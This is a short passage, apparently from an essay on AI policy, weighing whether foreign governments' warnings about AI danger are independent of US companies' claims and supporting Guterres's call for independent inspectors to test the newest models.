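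These foreign warnings therefore weaken the charge that officials are spreading American companies' marketing, especially where they rest on research that outsiders can repeat. The warnings aren't independent discoveries of the same danger, however, since many of the people involved read the same papers and attended the same meetings. The independent oversight Guterres demands would help, because inspectors who could test the newest models themselves would give governments evidence beyond the companies' own claims.
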